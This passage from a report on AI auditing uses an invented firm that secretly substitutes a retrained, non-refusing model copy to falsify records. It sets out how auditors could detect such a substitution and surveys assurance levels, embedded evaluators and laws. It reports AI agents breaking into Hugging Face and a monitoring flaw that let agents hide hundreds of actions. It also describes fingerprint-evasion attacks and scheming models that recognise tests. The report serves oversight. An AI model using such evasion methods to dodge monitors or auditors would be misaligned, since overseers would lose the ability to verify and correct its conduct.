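These methods are mostly meant to catch a seller who saves money by substituting a different model. The invented firm's copy, however, costs as much to run as the original and has almost the same weights. Cai and colleagues list fine-tuned variants among the possible substitutes but did not test one. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues tested a copy retrained to stop refusing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues define a model's identity by its family and size, so by their definition the firm's copy is the same model as the original.

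The nearest evidence comes from compressed copies of models, and it is discouraging. Earlier classifiers were about 98% accurate at identifying which of several unrelated models wrote a text. When Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell original models from compressed ones, accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. The obscure-facts test flagged none of nine services, although several ran compressed versions. A more sensitive question-by-question comparison separated four of the nine.

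Compression is an imperfect stand-in for the firm's retraining, because it changes all of a model's behavior slightly, while retraining changes some of it a great deal. Brief retraining on refusals probably wouldn't change the model's answer about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and it might not change how the model picks random digits. An auditor who relied on such questions could then ask thousands of them and still clear the firm.

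An operator could also train the copy to pass. Fang and colleagues cite an attack called GhostPrint, in which fine-tuning made a cheaper model pass some fingerprinting tests. The attack would be harder if the auditor kept the questions private and replaced them after each use.

The auditor has one advantage over the customers in these studies, who don't know how an honest seller hosts the model and so need a test that tolerates many settings. The auditor of the invented firm approved one configuration and can record reference answers from it, on the same hardware and with the same system prompt. The auditor would then have reason to ask about small differences that would be meaningless between two commercial providers.

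The auditor also knows which behavior the firm wanted to change, so it can send a disguised request to falsify a record and identify the model by whether it refuses. Dilution helps the auditor because these are exactly the tasks the router sends to the copy. If 80% of such requests go to the copy, at least one of two has a 96% chance of reaching it, compared with less than 10% for two ordinary tasks.

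An agent's compliance does not by itself prove a substitution, because the approved model might occasionally comply too. The auditor can run the same request through the approved configuration 300 times. If it refuses every time, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would comply in fewer than 1% of attempts, and the answer almost certainly came from something else.

### Sampling work inside the firm

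Anyone can send questions to a commercial service, but the invented firm's agents take tasks only from its employees, customers and other software. The auditor could ask a cooperative customer to submit the test requests. For example, the customer might ask an agent to backdate an inspection of the customer's own pump to satisfy an insurer, and correct the record afterwards. This only works for falsification that a customer could plausibly request, so it would not test whether an agent would follow a manager's instruction to hide a loss.

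Fang and colleagues' questions could go through the same channel. Their method worked when they rewrote the questions in ordinary language and sent them one at a time. They suggest placing the questions within ordinary workloads but have not tested this. A maintenance firm's agents might reasonably receive one question about a solvent's boiling point, but 300 such questions in an afternoon would look odd.

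The auditor can avoid sending anything by scoring a sample of work the agents have already done. Mei and colleagues' method suits this because it needs only prompts, replies and the approved weights. Each prompt must include all the documents and tool results the agent saw, or a reply that did come from the approved model may look surprising. If the firm hasn't already sent the auditor hashes of the prompts and replies, it could edit the prompts to fit the replies.

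Long replies could also hide the evidence. Suppose the copy begins a reply by agreeing to falsify something, where the approved model would have agreed once in 20,000 times. That first token adds about ten units of surprise. If the remaining tokens are ordinary and each adds a variance of one, the opening raises the score of a 30-token reply by about 1.8 standard deviations and that of a 400-token reply by only 0.5, both short of three standard deviations. The auditor would do better to score the opening separately, or to rerun the prompt and see whether the approved model refuses.

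A firm that rents a closed model can't give the auditor the weights, so only the developer could run this kind of scoring. The auditor could still use the obscure-facts test, which needs only answers from a trusted version of the model.

### An unannounced visit to the agents

An inspector on site can examine the machines as well as the answers. The first task is to preserve the evidence before the firm can reload the approved model. One inspector could explain the visit to management while another goes straight to the people who control the servers. If the firm rents its machines, the auditor could arrange in advance for the cloud provider to save a copy of their state when the inspectors arrive. The contract should also limit how long the firm may keep inspectors waiting, and count a longer delay as a failed check.

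The inspectors then pick agents at random from those at work. A list from the firm might leave out the agents they most need to check, so the inspectors could start from the accounts that made entries in customers' systems that morning.

For each selected agent, the inspectors find the running program and hash everything it has loaded: the weights, any adapters, the system prompt, the filter settings and the list of permitted tools. They compare the hashes with the approved fingerprints, using their own software rather than the firm's. This can be quick, because a 70-billion-parameter model occupies about 140 gigabytes, which a fast disk can read in little more than a minute, and many agents usually share one copy.

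Even if the file on disk is correct, the agent may be running a different model. Inspectors can check by giving the running agent a fixed text and recording the probability it assigns to each token. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, because they change with even small changes in the weights. Commercial services often withhold them, but an inspector on site can require them. The probabilities also vary somewhat with hardware and software, so the reference values should come from the same kind of machine.

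The inspectors can also question the agent directly. Fang and colleagues put their questions to coding agents in four setups, with the agents' usual system prompts in place, and got no false alarms, but they did not test whether the method would catch a substitute behind such an agent. The inspectors can pool the answers from all the agents if the router spreads the copy's work among them, but must judge each agent separately if only some run on the copy.

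To check the routing, the inspectors can follow live tasks from the agent to the machine that answers. The invented firm's copy handles about 14 tasks an hour, so an hour of watching would probably reveal a second destination if nobody intervened. But a manager who hears of the visit could switch the exception off, so the inspectors should also ask for the past week's network records and the router's change history, and compare them with what they see that day. The firm would need to explain any destination that received traffic every hour until the inspectors arrived.

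Inspectors can use interviews to learn where to look. They could ask several engineers, separately, how they would send a task to a different model, who has permission to do it and when somebody last did. They could ask the people who assign the work what they do when an agent refuses. Employees at Volkswagen and PIP knew about the deception, so someone at the firm may also know and prefer not to lie. But an engineer may be mistaken or repeat what a manager wants the inspectors to hear, so the inspectors would still need to find the file, routing rule or server the engineer described.

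## What do current AI audits, embedded evaluators and laws provide?

An inspector can search a firm's servers and question its engineers only if a contract or a law gives them the right. In late 2026, most arrangements for auditing AI apply to the few companies that develop the leading models. They range from tests lasting a few weeks to teams of outside evaluators who work in the developer's offices.

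### What each AI Assurance Level would detect

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of these developers. At each higher level, the auditor stays longer, sees more and takes less on trust. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
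| AAL-2 | At least several months; deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in unsampled systems; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered chips | Several million dollars a year |
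| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs across all machines, several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and systems without safeguards | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors draw most of their conclusions from evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Neither assumption holds for the invented firm, so it could pass a competent AAL-2 audit.

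An AAL-2 audit checks for substitution. The auditor develops a statistical signature for the tested model and uses it to confirm that the company has deployed the same one. This could catch a developer that submitted a special version for testing, as Meta did on LMArena, but the invented firm's retrained copy would be much harder to catch.

At AAL-3, software continuously monitors for model changes and undisclosed training. The auditor may examine any system or decision, and someone other than the company has to pay. An auditor with these powers could read the invented firm's routing rules at any time. But at this level, Brundage and colleagues still assume the monitoring works as intended. They say a very skeptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

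AAL-4 is the only level that includes hardware attestation and regular unannounced inspections. It also includes destructive tests of sample chips and rewards for whistleblowers who report hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues designed this level partly for agreements between rival governments, such as the United States and China, which would each expect the other to cheat if it could.

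In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A developer could therefore follow their recommendation without having an audit designed to catch fraud.

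An operator could adopt unannounced audits, one of AAL-4's methods, much sooner. European makers of medical devices already receive them, and a customer could write the right to conduct them into a maintenance contract today. The difficult part of AAL-4 is covering every machine that a large developer owns.

Current practice is near the bottom of the scale. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information METR could publish. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for each new release. Such a review can cover models that customers never see, but it relies heavily on what the company chooses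 to share.

Test results are hard to interpret even when the company is honest. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model.

### METR's team at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company for a long period, with access close to an employee's. Interest in embedded evaluators grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then extended this to six. The researchers had so much material that they delegated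 a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than their own.

In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions out of the monitoring system. An auditor who received only the system's alerts would have had little chance of noticing the flaw, because actions hidden from the system raise no alert. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

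OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had also agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redactions independently, so a reader could not tell whether something important was missing.

Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

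METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

The arrangement gives METR some of the benefits of a surprise inspection, because its team can open an internal tool without asking Anthropic to prepare a demonstration. The team works on Anthropic's computers, so the company could still learn what the team is interested in, but it would have less time to hide anything than PIP had before an announced audit.

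The ban on customer data would seriously hinder an auditor at the invented firm, who needs customers' records to find work missing from the firm's logs. The ban on model architecture would matter less for detecting a substitution, because an auditor can hash a model's weights without knowing how the model works. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because the evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic tries to share the details after an internal review when the risk justifies it.

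Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom than METR, which is in the top tier of a three-tier access system the company is developing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It has a narrow task and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Readers therefore learn little about an assessment from the label "external evaluator" unless they know which terms apply.

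### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo, which studies whether AI models might secretly work against their developers, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will test:

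1. Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behavior.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Apollo Research argues that an outsider can examine sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, so the developer gains credibility without revealing its secrets. It accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider can, but says that detecting scheming in a model takes different skills from building the model, and that an outside group can develop those skills by working with several developers. Arguing separately for deeper access, Apollo Research (2026) warns that if a deceptive model recognizes a test, an evaluator who sees only its answers could mistake it for a harmless one.

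Specific claims make the result easier to interpret, as stated criteria do in an accountant's engagement. But the assessor may never look for problems outside those claims. All four of Apollo's claims concern models deceiving OpenAI, so an assessment could confirm them all without testing for other kinds of deception, such as an operator substituting one model for another.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can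 say so.

This last rule resembles an auditor's request for a manager's signed statement. Under it, an engineer at the invented firm could tell the auditor about the second server, but the auditor could not report the server until they found it or management admitted it existed.

The other three assessments are narrower or less detailed. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will choose its own priorities within agreed limits. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which measure whether models follow their developers' intentions. Goodfire will analyze the models' internal calculations, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.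 Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work.

Critics said that the program fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo can interview, although Apollo may suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mother Jones notes that OpenAI admitted METR's work there would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

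OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In its announcement, OpenAI connects the program to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement among AI companies whose terms fall short of what Altman had promised.

On the published terms, the critics are right about the promise, because an ordinary employee can discuss work with a colleague without management's approval. Mowshowitz agrees but still welcomes the assessments, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily. The assessments' value will depend partly on how often OpenAI refuses requests and whether the published reports mention the refusals.

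### Team size, funding and dismissals

Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's team at Anthropic to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern, since three researchers could not read the relevant material themselves. A small team can do better if it limits itself to a few questions, as Apollo has, but its report then covers less of the company.

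Independence also depends on who pays and who chooses the assessor. Anthropic will directly fund evaluations by Accenture, a consulting company with which it already runs a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Arthur Andersen's large consulting fees from Enron are a good reason to take that argument seriously.

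Anthropic says evaluators should hold no stake in the company and not depend on it financially. It acknowledges that funding standards remain unsettled, and it has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The company would not pay these evaluators directly, but it could still choose different ones next time.

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers could make other employees cautious about talking to evaluators. On 1 October, the company announced that it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The case included work involving an external organization that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The researchers then published an open letter asking OpenAI's board and safety committees to protect open discussion of safety concerns.

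OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the three safety researchers for raising concerns. It said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, but gave no details because it keeps employment matters private (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). An outsider cannot judge who is right from these statements. Even if the dismissals were justified, they matter to an auditor because other employees who are unsure what the rules allow may decide to say nothing. Clear written permission to answer an evaluator's questions would help, as would interviews without a manager present.

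### What resident bank examiners can and cannot see

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks cannot choose or dismiss their examiners, as AI developers can when an evaluation is voluntary.

Research on banks suggests that closer supervision reduces risk. In 2020, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. The largest banks in a district get more attention from supervisors than banks of the same size that rank lower in another district. The banks with more supervision held safer loans, had steadier earnings and were no less profitable. The comparison measures the amount of supervision, so it can't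 show how much of the benefit came from having examiners in the building.

Resident examiners can also miss large problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its London office while dozens of examiners were working at the bank. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the bank had left information about the trades out of routine reports and that its regulator had not followed up on warning signs. Examiners inside the bank could ask for the missing information, but they first had to notice that it was missing.

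Examiners who stay at a bank for a long time may also start to think like bankers. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and a culture that discouraged staff from raising concerns. Regulators can rotate examiners to limit this, but each departing examiner takes some knowledge of the bank with them.

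Apollo's four months at OpenAI leave little time for such loyalty to develop, but also little time to learn how the company works. METR takes a different precaution at Anthropic by keeping its embedded team separate, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

### When the laws require a check

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

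The audits apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an independent auditor must check each year whether they comply with the law. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the framework must cover, among other things, risks from internal use of the models, protection of unreleased weights against unauthorized changes, and how to decide when a modified model needs a new review.

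An auditor could use these requirements to look for an undisclosed model inside the company. But an annual audit is scheduled, so a developer could prepare for it.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $3 million, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026). If one audit a year had an 80% chance of detecting a violation and the developer then paid one maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $2.4 million. That is less than 0.5% of revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers. A damaged reputation might cost the company much more.

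TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, replied that both specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. But without such standards, even capable auditors could apply different tests to the same developer.

Accounts of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differ. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the act requires a single independent audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says the amended act, like California's frontier AI law, relies on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. On either account, New York does not require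 regular independent audits.

Two California bills from the 2025–26 session deal mainly with who does the checking. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as first drafted, would have let the state designate private organizations to certify AI developers that volunteered. These organizations would have largely decided for themselves how to monitor the developers.

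Annex VII of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to audit the provider's quality management system periodically. The notified body may also run further tests on the AI system, but the annex does not require unannounced visits. Of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems can require this procedure, and providers of the others assess themselves. National market surveillance authorities can inspect without notice, but no minimum frequency applies, so a provider may never be inspected.

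In the White House Accord of September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see.

| Law or agreement | Who it covers | Independent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest frontier developers | Annual audit, from 2028 |
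| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | At most a single audit when the developer first qualifies |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | AI auditors | Does not itself require audits |
| California SB 813 (bill, first draft) | Developers that seek certification | Depends on the certifying organization |
| EU AI Act, Annex VII | Some providers of high-risk systems | Periodic audits |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed it | Voluntary use of an outside auditor or evaluator |

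None of these requires a minimum number of unannounced checks or continuous monitoring by an independent party.

### Companies that retrain and run their own agents

The Illinois law would not cover the invented firm, which is far too small a developer. Retraining a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 calculations, at roughly six per weight for each token. That is less than one two-millionth of the law's threshold. A much larger company would also stay below the threshold if it only retrained other developers' models. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says that the Act's duties do not fall on "ordinary business users".

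Some laws regulate companies by how they use AI rather than by how much computing power they used to train it. National Law Review cites Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which covers systems that make important decisions about consumers in areas such as employment, housing and credit. The act probably wouldn't cover the invented firm's record-keeping agents.

Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the legal duties of its provider. Companies that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. This could preserve useful evidence, but the Act does not require an independent party to review the logs continuously. An agent that only files maintenance and billing records might not count as high-risk at all.

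Ordinary laws against fraud and false safety records still apply to the firm. An investigator could use these laws once someone found a false record, but they do not give customers a routine way to check which model wrote a record.

Contracts are more likely to reach such a firm. National Law Review expects the Illinois law to change the terms that businesses negotiate with AI suppliers and the checks they make before buying. The firm's customers could also demand an audit, but they would need to ask for one that covers the copy of the model the firm had retrained. If a bank asked only for the audit report on the original model, the firm could hand over a genuine report from the model's developer.
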